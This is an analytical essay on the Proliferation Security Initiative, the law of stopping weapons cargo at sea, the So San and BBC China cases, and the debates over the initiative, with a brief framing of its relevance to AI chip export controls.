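# The Proliferation Security Initiative and the 2003 BBC China seizure, and what they imply for policing AI hardware

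## What the PSI is and how states may stop cargo

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary arrangement among states for stopping shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD), the missiles that deliver them, and the materials and equipment used to make them. The United States and ten other governments launched it in 2003. It is not based on a treaty and created no new law. Participating states promise to use their existing powers, and to use them together. They call this interdiction, which means stopping a shipment in transit by diverting, boarding, searching, detaining or seizing it, or by denying it passage.

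Governments that restrict the sale of AI chips face a similar problem, because a chip, like a centrifuge part, can change hands several times after it leaves the factory. How much they can learn from the PSI depends on what states are asked to do under it, what those states may legally do, and what it has achieved. Its most famous case, the October 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the BBC China, is also its most disputed.

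### The So San

An incident in the Arabian Sea sped up the creation of the PSI. On 9 December 2002 the Spanish warship Navarra approached a freighter, the So San, several hundred miles off Yemen. The freighter was flying no flag and tried to escape. The Spanish fired warning shots, shot at a cable strung along the ship to clear the way, and sent in a boarding party by helicopter. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) reports that American intelligence had tipped off the Spanish. Inspectors found 15 complete Scud-type ballistic missiles hidden on board, along with 15 warheads and oxidizer for missile fuel.

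Then Spain and the United States let the ship go, and the missiles went on to Yemen. The right to board a ship does not include the right to keep its cargo, and the two states had a legal basis only for boarding. The North Korean registry had no ship called So San, so the vessel could not claim the protection of a North Korean flag. But the missiles were conventional arms that one government was selling to another. *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, explains that the sale broke no national or international rule. Neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group whose members limit their missile exports. Yemen claimed the missiles as its property and reportedly promised Washington that it would neither pass them on nor buy more from North Korea.

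Accounts of the So San's nationality disagree. The Congressional Research Service calls the ship North Korean-flagged but also reports that it was not in the North Korean registry. NTI describes a Cambodian-registered freighter with a North Korean crew. The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* calls it North Korean, while the same group's *Proliferation Security Initiative* page calls it flagless. The difference matters because if the ship had a valid Cambodian registration, Cambodia's government would ordinarily have to agree to a full search. The facts least in doubt are that the So San was showing no flag and that the North Korean registry had no record of it, which were sufficient grounds to board it and check its nationality.

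### Who may stop a ship, and where

A state's power to stop cargo depends mostly on where the ship is. A ship in port is inside the port state's territory, so customs officers and police can search it and seize goods much as they could in a warehouse on shore, provided that the state's law forbids the goods or the way they were declared. Without such a law, officers may have to return the goods even if they were exactly what they were looking for.

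The territorial sea reaches up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign here too, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, which lets them sail through without permission as long as they do nothing to harm the state's peace, good order or security. Lawyers disagree about whether a merchant ship loses that right merely by carrying missile parts past one country on the way to another. A state that stops such a ship in its territorial sea therefore takes a legal risk that it would not take in port.

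The high seas lie further out, and no state is sovereign there. (The economic zones that extend to 200 miles count as high seas for most navigation purposes.) To keep order there, the law puts each ship under the authority of the state that registers it, called the flag state. In peacetime, only the flag state may stop and search the ship, unless it consents to another state doing so.

There are a few exceptions. Under the Convention's right of visit, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship if it reasonably suspects, for instance, that the ship is engaged in piracy or slave trading, or that it has no nationality. The exception for stateless ships matters most for weapons cargo, and the Spanish used it to board the So San. Carrying nuclear or missile goods is not on the Convention's list, so even a navy that is certain a properly registered ship is carrying them still needs the flag state's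 consent. Boarding a ship to check its nationality also does not by itself settle what may be done with the cargo.

Stopping a ship on the high seas therefore depends on the flag state, and shipowners can choose their flag state. A flag of convenience is a registry open to foreign owners, who use it to save on taxes and wages or to avoid stricter rules at home. The Congressional Research Service counted 35 countries with such registries in 2018. The largest by tonnage were Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. More than 70% of commercial ships were registered outside their owner's country. Ships can also switch registries quickly, which makes them harder to track.

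The same briefing cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that flag-of-convenience ships accounted for over 70% of reported sea transfers of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades. Because so much of the world's fleet sails under foreign flags anyway, the figure may be weak evidence that smugglers prefer them. But it does mean that a few small governments can give or refuse consent for many of the searches that other states would want to make.

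Warships and other state ships on non-commercial service are immune from boarding by other states, and military aircraft have similar protection. The Congressional Research Service calls this a key gap and cites a case from the summer of 2002, the same year as the So San. A Pakistani C-130 military transport plane collected a missile shipment in North Korea, and no PSI state could lawfully have intercepted it. A buyer that can send military aircraft therefore avoids most of the difficulties a smuggler faces when using a rented freighter.

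A state controls the airspace above its land and territorial sea, so it can refuse a suspect civil aircraft permission to cross, order it to land, or search it when it stops to refuel. Nobody can board a plane over open ocean, so air interdiction depends on the plane crossing or stopping in a country that is willing to act.

The UN Security Council can add to these powers, since its resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind all states. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control WMD-related materials within its territory, at its borders and in transit. American drafts had called on states to interdict shipments where necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the word "interdict" was removed after China objected, leaving a milder call for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". The Council later went further on North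 Korea with Resolution 1874 of 2009, which set out procedures for stopping weapons cargo going to or from the country.

Finished missiles are rarely shipped, and much of what a weapons programme buys abroad is ordinary industrial equipment, such as pumps, valves, special steels and machine tools. Goods with both civilian and weapons uses are called dual-use goods. A customs officer who inspects a crate of aluminium tubes can seldom tell whether they will end up in a factory or a uranium enrichment plant. States therefore have export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods to certain places or users. Officials can enforce these laws in port when an exporter has no licence or got one by lying about the customer.

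This explains why states so often stop cargo in harbours, and over paperwork. People who work on the PSI talk of the "broken tail-light scenario", after the police habit of pulling a driver over for a minor fault to look inside the car. Officials who suspect a cargo look through all their powers, including customs, safety and licensing rules, for one that lets them hold it.

### The launch and the Statement

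President George W. Bush announced the PSI in Kraków, Poland, on 31 May 2003. The ten countries that joined the United States at the start were Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. The idea came partly from a White House strategy published in December 2002, which called for stronger means of stopping WMD materials on their way to hostile states and terrorist groups. The boarding of the So San that same month gave the administration an embarrassing example of the problem and a reason to move fast.

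The eleven governments met several times over the summer and in September 2003 published the Statement of Interdiction Principles, a non-binding text that states endorse to take part in the PSI. One of its four main commitments is to interdict, alone or with others, any transfer of WMD, the missiles that carry them or the goods used to make either, when the sender or receiver is a government or private group "of proliferation concern". The Statement names no country, and the states involved in each case decide who is of concern, though John Bolton, then the US under-secretary of state for arms control, said in November 2003 that the targets would be non-state actors and states pursuing WMD in breach of international law.

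They also agree to exchange information quickly about suspect shipments, to protect the secrets they receive in doing so, and to put resources into interdiction. They agree to review their own laws, strengthen them where necessary, and work to strengthen international law as well. The last commitment is the operational one. As far as their own laws and their international obligations allow, endorsing states are to take these steps:

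- Neither carry such cargo themselves nor let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it.
- Board and search ships under their own flag, in their own waters or beyond the territorial seas of other states, on reasonable suspicion, and seize what they find. They may do this on their own initiative or when another state shows good cause.
- "Seriously consider providing consent" when another state asks to board and search one of their ships, and to seize WMD-related cargo found on it.
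- Stop and search suspect ships in their own ports and waters, and make inspection a condition of entering or leaving.
- Require suspect aircraft crossing their airspace to land for inspection, or refuse them transit in advance.
- Inspect suspect cargo and seize illicit goods when their ports or airfields serve as transshipment points, places where cargo moves from one carrier to another.

The commitments are firm where a state would be acting at home or on its own ships, where it already had the authority. The third item, the only one that would have a state let a foreign navy board its ships, commits the state only to seriously consider a request, so a government can refuse without breaking its word. The founders could hardly have written anything stronger into a text meant to attract many signatories, since the right to refuse boarding is close to the core of a flag state's authority.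 The United States has tried to strengthen the commitment through separate bilateral agreements that settle in advance how a flag state will respond to a boarding request.

The Congressional Research Service says it is not clear that the Statement would have kept the missiles from reaching Yemen had it existed in December 2002. That seems right, and may even overstate what the PSI could have done. The Spanish boarded the ship without the Statement, but they had no law against the cargo, and a non-binding text limited to action under existing law could not have supplied one. Security Council resolutions later did, by banning North Korean missile exports. The PSI could have helped if Yemen had endorsed it, by making it awkward for Yemen to order the missiles. Yemen and Cambodia are both now on the list of endorsing states.

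### How it runs

The PSI's founders described it as "an activity not an organization". It has no secretariat or headquarters, and endorsing states pay no dues. Even in the United States it has no dedicated budget line. The Congressional Research Service found the money scattered across other programmes. The largest identifiable sum was $4 million that Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend on the PSI in the 2017 fiscal year, out of funds for securing and dismantling weapons abroad. The twentieth-anniversary statement (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2023) still included the phrase "flexible, voluntary global initiative".

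A state joins by publicly endorsing the Statement. The other participants then encourage it to review its laws, name a contact point for interdiction requests, identify ships, aircraft or other assets it could contribute, attend exercises, and consider signing a boarding agreement. None of these steps is compulsory, and no body checks whether a state has taken them or objects if it hasn't.

The PSI's limited coordination comes from the Operational Experts Group, a group of military, police, customs, intelligence, legal and diplomatic officials from the more active states. It plans exercises, works through legal questions and helps other governments build their ability to act. For years it had 21 member states, but the PSI's official page, *Operational Experts Group*, now lists 20. Russia is no longer listed. Most members are European or North American. Argentina is the only South American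 member, and there are no African members.

Exercises are the PSI's most visible activity. The Arms Control Association counts more than 85 exercises and workshops between 2003 and 2018. One of the larger ones, Deep Sabre II, brought about 2,000 people, 18 ships and eight aircraft from 19 countries to Singapore in October 2009. According to NTI, the participants discussed PSI problems around a table, rehearsed intercepting a merchant ship at sea, and then diverted the ship to port, where civilian agencies searched it. This sequence follows the law fairly closely, because a navy can bring a ship in, but customs officers on shore usually hold the power to open containers and keep what is inside.

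The exercises have continued. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for Pacific Shield 25. The PSI's *APER Joint Statement* (2025), issued by the participants, lists academic sessions and a table-top exercise, live drills off the Boso Peninsula with Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces, and a port exercise in Tokyo Bay with the Japanese coast guard, customs and police. Later that month, the PSI's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* reported another exercise, in France. The burden of hosting was uneven, at least early on, with the United States hosting 11 of the 40 exercises held in the first six years.

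### Who takes part, and who stays out

In 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative. The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024), dated 19 November 2024, lists 116 endorsers, including the Holy See, and the Tokyo statement of December 2025 gives the same total. Most of the recent growth came in 2024. Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Togo and Zambia endorsed the Statement at a meeting in Marrakesh early that year, and by October Tonga had become the year's ninth new endorser, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024). The push into Africa was deliberate, as Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under-secretary for arms control, had called the continent "underrepresented", Davenport (2023) reports in *PSI Celebrates 20 Years*.

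The number of endorsing states overstates how many are active. More than 100 had endorsed the initiative by 2023, but 70 came to its twentieth-anniversary meeting that year on the South Korean island of Jeju. The endorsers do include states that matter for shipping, such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. They also include Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where much of the world's cargo changes ships.

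The states that have not endorsed the Statement matter at least as much as those that have. They include China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran, North Korea, Brazil and South Africa. The Arms Control Association notes that China and Pakistan have supplied technology to other countries' weapons or missile programmes. Two of the states whose exports PSI participants might most want to watch have therefore not promised to help. Indonesia, whose islands border some of the busiest sea lanes in Asia, turned down a direct request from Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in March 2006, saying that the PSI contravened the law of the sea. A few months later its defence minister talked of cooperating case by case. India has only sent observers to exercises.

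Russia joined the PSI in May 2004 and sat in its Operational Experts Group until Italy withdrew its invitation to a meeting of the group in Rome, apparently in October 2022. TASS's *Moscow protests Italy's move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting* reports that the Russian foreign ministry accused the United States and NATO of using the PSI for their own ends and said Russia would not regard itself as party to anything agreed there. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* of Russia dates the end of its participation to 2023. Because the PSI has no treaty, Russia had no withdrawal procedure to follow.

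Some governments help without endorsing. Taiwan is not on the list, but it has taken part in interdictions of WMD-related cargo all the same.

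## Four views of the PSI

People disagree about the PSI mainly over whether its lack of a treaty, staff and a decision-making procedure matters. Supporters think it works because it lacks them. Sceptics doubt that a pledge without new powers changes what states do. Objectors fear that it lets a few governments choose whose ships to search. Reformers like its purpose but want it backed by money, staff or law. Some people, including several officials who built the initiative, hold more than one of these views.

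### Supporters: speed without a vote

In Arms Control Today's *Interview With John Bolton*, from November 2003, Bolton, the official most closely associated with the PSI, argued that national export controls and the agreements coordinating them were not completely effective, since a black market in weapons parts was still thriving. The Arms Control Association reported that he also thought many older arms control accords restricted the United States but not governments willing to cheat. If he was right, another treaty would mostly bind states that were already complying. He wanted a way to intercept cargo that got past the existing rules.

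*The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Belcher, 2011), a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, reconstructs why officials in Washington settled on a political pledge over three alternatives. The first was to board suspect ships without permission and hope that the practice would become accepted law. Bolton apparently favoured this, but other states might have treated such boardings as acts of war. The second was to try to add weapons trafficking to the Law of the Sea Convention's short list of reasons for boarding a foreign ship. But that treaty had taken decades to negotiate, reopening one article could have reopened others, and the United States had little influence over changes because it had never ratified the treaty. The third was a new treaty in which states promised to use their existing powers. This would have carried more legitimacy, but the bargaining might have weakened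 it and would have taken years, while intelligence reports of suspect shipments were arriving often.

Supporters say that a pledge can be stronger than a treaty because its founders don't need everyone's agreement. Spring (2004) argued in *Harnessing the Power of Nations for Arms Control*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that treaty bodies working by consensus end up with the policy that their least willing member will accept. The PSI's founders avoided this by choosing which countries to invite. According to Belcher, the Americans went to Britain and Australia first and then to eight other democracies. They left out Russia and China, which they expected to block agreement or fail to keep it. President Bush then announced the initiative before anyone had agreed on a text. Belcher calls it a "bluff" at that stage, meant to worry smugglers while diplomats worked out what it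 was.

In her account of the last round of talks, Bolton used the text's weakness to get it adopted. In September 2003 France wanted more references to international law and more time. Bolton answered that a non-binding text could easily be changed later, though he had no intention of changing it. He reminded the other delegations that their heads of government had already agreed to the idea with Bush. Then he told them that he would publish the principles as they stood and that any state that disagreed could leave, but none did.

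The whole process took a little over three months. By comparison, in 2005 governments adopted a protocol to the main convention on crimes against shipping that made it an offence to knowingly carry material for illicit weapons programmes by sea. By mid-2011, Belcher found, thirteen states had ratified it, and their ships made up about 7% of the world's merchant tonnage. This comparison makes the PSI look better than it should, because the protocol creates criminal law and the Statement of Interdiction Principles does not. Still, a government that wanted to act in 2003 could not have waited for the protocol.

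Supporters value avoiding a vote as much as avoiding a long negotiation. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a law review article, Yoo and Sulmasy (2006) argue that China would probably have vetoed any Security Council resolution authorising interdictions at sea, and they call the PSI's lack of structure its greatest asset. In a Tokyo speech published by Scoop as *Stopping the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction in the Asian-Pacific Region*, a speaker for the Bush administration similarly called the PSI's status as an activity and not an organisation "a fundamental reason for PSI's success to date".

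*The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute Press, 2009) is the fullest defence of the PSI. Robert Joseph, who helped to create the PSI and later took over Bolton's post at the State Department, led the study. It says an interdiction normally begins when one government learns of a shipment. That government stops the cargo itself if it has the legal power and the means, and otherwise alerts one or two governments that are better placed. The other endorsing states need not know, and none of them can block the operation, an arrangement that one official interviewed for the study called "multinational, not multilateral".

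Belcher concedes that because the pledge isn't binding, states can choose when to honour it, leave the work to others, or walk away more easily than from a treaty. She argues that governments would still act because heads of government made the pledge, so an American president could phone a reluctant counterpart and remind him of it. The founding states also already wanted to stop such cargo. The United States later negotiated binding boarding agreements with shipping registries whose cooperation was less certain. Belcher calls this combination of a loose pledge and binding agreements a hybrid.

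Supporters also count shipments that never set out as successes. In June 2007, for example, a country that American officials did not name refused to let a Syrian plane cross its airspace on the way to North Korea, and the flight did not take place. All the officials interviewed for the National Institute Press study thought the PSI had a powerful deterrent effect, but they had helped set it up or run it, so their agreement is weak evidence. The same study reports that some smugglers adapted by sending sensitive goods by air, avoiding PSI states' ports and making sure to fly a valid flag. This fits with the PSI having made smuggling harder, but it also means that some of the trade continued by other routes.

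### Sceptics: the same powers under a new name

Boese made the sceptical case in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005). He was research director of the Arms Control Association, which favours treaties but was not hostile to interdiction. He pointed out that Germany and other countries had stopped weapons-related cargo in transit before the PSI existed. The PSI gave states no new legal powers or duties. An endorsing state that stops a shipment therefore uses powers it already had, and often intelligence that an ally would have shared anyway. Anyone who credits the PSI needs to show that events would have gone differently without it.

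The So San case supports this argument better than any case Boese mentions. Spain and the United States boarded the ship without the PSI, and the pledge would not have given them the right to keep the missiles.

Officials have seldom given outsiders the evidence that might answer the sceptics. Within months of the launch they claimed successes but said that details would expose intelligence sources. Some governments also prefer to keep their help secret. These reasons are believable, but the public has only totals and a handful of anonymous cases. Even the National Institute Press study calls the official releases partial and episodic.

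Officials have contradicted each other about the BBC China, the case they cited most often. John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told Arms Control Today that the operation was "separate" from the PSI. But he also said, Boese reports, that the initiative could be very important if governments made it work, because it raised the cost of smuggling and left smugglers fewer routes.

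Stephen Rademaker, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the sceptics were using a "bizarre measure" of success when they counted operations. He thought it was impossible to say whether an operation involving several PSI states was a PSI operation. In his view, the initiative existed to build habits of communication and to encourage governments to improve their laws, so the administration would regard it as a success for the PSI when endorsing states stopped a cargo together.

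Rademaker is probably right that habits of cooperation are hard to separate from the operations they make easier. But his rule would credit the PSI with almost any interdiction by a group of American allies, including ones they would have carried out in 2002, so no evidence could count against it. A former senior official quoted by the National Institute Press defined a PSI interdiction more narrowly, as one whose participants consciously connected it with the initiative. Researchers could at least check that by asking the participants or reading their papers. But this would show only what officials had in mind, and they might have done the same thing without the pledge.

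### Objectors: a group that appointed itself

China has said from the start that it shares the PSI's aim. Liu Jieyi, who ran the foreign ministry's arms control department, told an interviewer that his government was "fully opposed to proliferation" but had serious reservations about how the group planned to stop ships and planes, Dawn reported. A later Chinese white paper on arms control, covered in TerraDaily's *China Wont Sign On To PSI*, emphasized multilateralism and improving the existing non-proliferation regime. In March 2006, Indonesia's foreign minister, Hassan Wirajuda, complained more bluntly that the PSI had not come out of a multilateral process and was the project of a group of countries with a common goal.

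The legal side of the objection rests on the Law of the Sea Convention, which does not list weapons cargo as a ground for boarding a ship without consent. The Convention also reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes. It has a rule for ships carrying nuclear substances through coastal waters, which suggests that its drafters did not think such cargo ended the right of innocent passage. In the objectors' view, navies that agree among themselves to search for weapons cargo are working around a bargain that all seafaring states made together.

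They also complain that the participants judge who is "of proliferation concern". Belcher reports that the founders discussed drawing up a list, with North Korea and Iran as the obvious entries, but dropped the idea after a long debate because they wanted room to act against others. A government outside the group could therefore see its own trade come under suspicion without any change in the rules. The So San gives it some reason to worry. Washington released the missiles partly for legal reasons but also, as Belcher notes, because it valued Yemen as a partner against terrorism. It is hard to imagine Washington being as lenient if the ship had been sailing to Iran.

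North Korea, a target of the PSI, announced that it would treat a boarding of its ships as an act of war. China, and Russia before it joined, feared that the PSI would become a de facto blockade of North Korea. The first PSI exercise, held off Australia, was indeed designed as a signal to Pyongyang. When South Korea endorsed the Statement in May 2009, a day after the North's second nuclear test, a North Korean state body called the endorsement a declaration of war. Some Indian critics saw the PSI as aimed at Iran, and the analyst Subhash Kapila argued in 2004 that India should have no part in an American-led strategy against that country.

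Protests from North Korea and Iran are weak evidence about the law, because both countries had shipments to protect. Indonesia's protests are harder to dismiss, because it has no weapons programme to hide.

Supporters such as Yoo and Sulmasy reply that the Statement leaves freedom of navigation unchanged because it limits states to action under existing law. They are right about the wording, but the objectors had some grounds for their fear. Bolton apparently wanted to go beyond existing law, and the limit is there partly because allied governments and other American officials vehemently opposed this.

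Belcher suggests a way to test how sincere the legal objection is. Several governments cite America's failure to ratify the Law of the Sea Convention as a reason for distrust. If the United States ratified it and those governments still refused to join the PSI, their legal argument would look like a pretext. The United States had not ratified the convention when she wrote.

China, at least, has been consistent, and it now makes the same argument about other cargo. When the United States seized a Russian-flagged tanker in the Atlantic, China's foreign ministry called the seizure a serious violation of international law and objected to sanctions imposed without the Security Council's authorisation (Mo, 2026, *China says US seizure of Russian-flagged tanker violates international law*). The ministry took a similar line on European plans to board tankers carrying Russian oil (China's Ministry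 of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026*). Neither case involved the PSI or weapons, but requiring Security Council approval would give China a veto, which the PSI's supporters designed it to avoid.

Belcher wants more agreements like the PSI, but warns that other major powers could follow the precedent by forming their own coalitions of the willing, setting the agenda and leaving the United States out.

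### Reformers: keep the idea and give it some support

The 9/11 Commission wanted the United States to strengthen the PSI. In the 2007 law that carried out the commission's recommendations, Congress urged the president to issue a directive giving agencies clear authority and responsibilities for the PSI, and to have each agency request money for it every year. This was a "sense of Congress" provision, so the president was free to ignore it. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who had long worked on securing Soviet weapons, and Barack Obama, then also a senator, sponsored legislation to help foreign governments detect and stop the kinds of shipments the PSI targets themselves.

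As president, Obama went further, calling in Prague on 5 April 2009 for efforts such as the PSI to be turned into "durable international institutions". The next day his deputy secretary of state, James Steinberg, explained that the PSI and a sister initiative on nuclear terrorism had run very informally and could use "small central mechanisms" for coordination. In May the Operational Experts Group agreed to name one government as the PSI's focal point, beginning with the United States. Administration officials indicated that this met the goal set in Prague. A year later the National Security Strategy referred to a durable international "effort" instead of an institution.

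Reformers worry that the PSI depends on enthusiasm and will weaken as that enthusiasm fades. Much of the evidence for this comes from the PSI's supporters. Belcher calls high-level attention a double-edged sword because momentum can fade when leaders change, and she thinks the PSI lost some under Obama. The National Institute Press study counted nine exercises in 2004, five in 2008 and four planned for 2009, and it warned of "initiative fatigue". Officials rotate out of their jobs, and their successors had no central record of past operations to learn from. American military commands paid for exercises out of their ordinary operating budgets, so the PSI competed with their other expenses.

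Some proposals would change the PSI much more. The maritime analyst Mark Valencia suggested a formal organisation, perhaps inside the United Nations, that would assess intelligence, fund activities and recommend or decide on interdictions. Joel Doolin, writing in the *Naval War College Review* in 2006, proposed amending the Law of the Sea Convention to let warships board vessels suspected of weapons trafficking. He thought boarding agreements might achieve the same result more slowly without an amendment, because as more states signed them, such searches would become normal practice and eventually customary law.

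Supporters answer that a deciding body would ruin the PSI. The National Institute Press study points to the years that the Security Council and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, spent on North Korea and Iran. It argues that governments would almost certainly not stop a ship if they needed a formal decision first. Belcher adds that there may be little time to catch a shipment, and that a few participants would reportedly leave if the PSI became formal, though she calls the evidence for this anecdotal. The Security Council had its best opportunity to change the law with Resolution 1540, months after the BBC China seizure, and did not take it.

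These are good arguments against Valencia's plan, but they don't apply to the more modest reforms. Neither a budget line nor an archive would give anyone a veto. The National Institute Press study recommended both, along with regular high-level meetings and a public website. It was also open to a rotating chair and, cautiously, a very small secretariat. It opposed only a body that would have to approve operations. Yet there was still no budget line by 2018, and there has never been a secretariat. Fear of vetoes cannot explain why such small changes were not made. A lack of interest in Washington seems more likely, which is what the reformers had worried about.

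### What the disagreement turns on

Several of these arguments depend on facts or points of law that evidence could at least narrow:

- Did the governments that stopped the BBC China do anything because of the PSI that they would not have done without it? Supporters and sceptics give opposite answers about the same few days.
- Have shipments failed to arrive because of the PSI, or have buyers found other routes and suppliers? Deterrence leaves few traces, and governments keep most of the relevant records secret.
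- When a flag state agrees to a boarding, in advance or on the day, how much has it agreed to? A right to search is worth less if nobody may keep the cargo, or if the owner can move the ship to another registry.
- Is the consent of the flag state or port state enough to make an interdiction legitimate, or should the Security Council have a say? Part of this is a question of law. The rest is about whom governments trust to choose the targets.

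## The BBC China: what was seized, who stopped it and what it changed

In early October 2003, officials unloaded five containers of centrifuge parts from a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China, in the southern Italian port of Taranto. The parts were bound for Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The American government said nothing in public about the ship until 31 December, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. American officials then confirmed it and claimed that the PSI had stopped the ship and that the seizure had probably contributed to Libya's decision.

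Either claim could be true without the other. The seizure could have led Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, to give up his weapons programs even if the PSI had played no part in it, or the PSI could have stopped a cargo whose loss hardly mattered to him.

### The factory and the paperwork

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall. This leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which can sustain a chain reaction. One machine separates very little, so a plant sends the gas through thousands of them. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

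Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a fairly advanced type that inspectors called the L-2. The supplier was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who was selling enrichment technology abroad. The first parts arrived in December 2002, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Daniel Salisbury estimates in *AQ Khan Redux?* (RUSI, 2023) that a plant of that size would need about a million parts. Khan's associates arranged for a factory in Malaysia to make many of the parts.

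The factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian police described its role in the *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), republished by Iran Watch. They traced the order to B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was close to Khan. Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. He sent the company a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, who set up machine tools, advised on materials and took back his drawings whenever the workers finished a component. Tinner also wiped drawings from the factory's computer, and the staff assumed he was protecting trade secrets.

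The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. It had bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tube and bar in Singapore, in grades that needed no licence, and Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover the finished parts. The police also accepted that the company's managers did not know what they were making. This was politically sensitive because the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, though The Washington Times (2004) reported that he had no management role. But the managers' ignorance is believable, since Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. Similar pieces go into many other machines, so an inspector would first have had to know who the buyer was to recognise them.

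SCOPE shipped the parts to Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003. Its records list Aryash Trading Company as the recipient of all four, but its parent company said the customer was another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. The police also found a delivery note addressed to Gulf Technical for goods that went, on Tinner's instructions, to a third firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. They found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya.

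Tahir sent the fourth batch on from Dubai. The ship's manifest described it as "used machine parts", according to William Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017). Tobey served on President Bush's National Security Council staff and interviewed nine former officials who had dealt with the case. American officials had earlier told reporters that the manifest did not list the cargo at all, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, though they may only have meant that it did not mention centrifuges. Someone had changed the cargo's description, but the boxes still had SCOPE's logo on them. By 10 November, officers from the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, were in Malaysia asking the police for help.

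### The diversion to Taranto

American and British intelligence agencies learned in September that a German freighter would leave the Gulf with the parts. They told the German authorities, who contacted the ship's owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic. The company ordered the ship to divert to Italy, according to *U.S. Nabbed Libya Nuke Parts*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News. By then the BBC China had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya.

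Officials boarded the freighter only in Italy. An American warship had escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). Tobey dates its arrival in Taranto to 3 October, while the Malaysian police and Salisbury give 4 October. Some early reports made the seizure sound like a naval action, including Voice of America's *US Says Libyan-Bound Nuclear Equipment Seized* (2003), which described "a U.S.-led naval operation" in the Mediterranean.

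The unloading was quick and secret. According to one account that Salisbury cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby.

The ship's flag is another source of confusion. The BBC China appears to have flown the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean registry that many German shipowners use, although Tobey and Salisbury both call it German-flagged and Voice of America called it German-registered. Tobey also writes that Germany consented as the country where the owners resided, which fits the Caribbean flag better because it would be an odd way to describe a flag state.

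If the ship was Antiguan, the government with authority over it on the high seas was not a founder of the PSI and did not sign a boarding agreement with the United States until 2010. This did not matter, because nobody needed to board the ship at sea. The owner had the right to send it wherever it liked, and the Italians could search it in port. American officials called the company "extremely cooperative". If it had refused, they would have had less than two days to get the flag state's consent or find another solution.

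Unlike Yemen, which had reclaimed the So San's missiles, Libya could hardly reclaim its cargo without admitting to a nuclear programme it had hidden from inspectors.

### What the containers held

The Malaysian police published a count of the parts, all of them aluminium:

| Component | Number |
| --- | ---: |
| Casings | 2,208 |
| Molecular pumps | 2,208 |
| Crash rings | 2,208 |
| Top ends | 1,680 |
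| Stationary tubes | 1,056 |
| Top spacers | 608 |
| Clamp holders | 400 |
| Flanges | 4,525 |
| Positioners | 10,549 |

These add up to 25,442 pieces. The police described them as "several items" from the containers, so there may have been others. Each centrifuge has one casing, so the shipment held casings for at most 2,208 machines, about a fifth of Libya's order.

Officials told reporters that the cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with SCOPE's $3.4 million contract for all four batches. Khan's mark-up may explain some of the difference. Salisbury repeats a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, then director of the CIA. The agency believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million for the whole project, but when its officers mentioned this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans said they thought the price was $200 million.

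The shipment contained no rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium isotopes and are among the hardest parts to make. IAEA inspectors found that Libya had received no rotating parts for the 10,000 machines. It had two complete L-2 centrifuges for testing, which had come from Pakistan in 2000. The L-2 parts already in Libya were still in unopened boxes when inspectors saw them in January 2004. Another 2,208 casings would not have enabled Libya to enrich uranium. Libya lost some time and money because of the seizure, but the cargo was probably more useful to the CIA as evidence than to Libya as equipment.

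### The container that got through

The authorities who seized the BBC China missed one container of L-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to a footnote in the IAEA's May 2004 report. The Libyans reported its arrival themselves, and the container left the country again.

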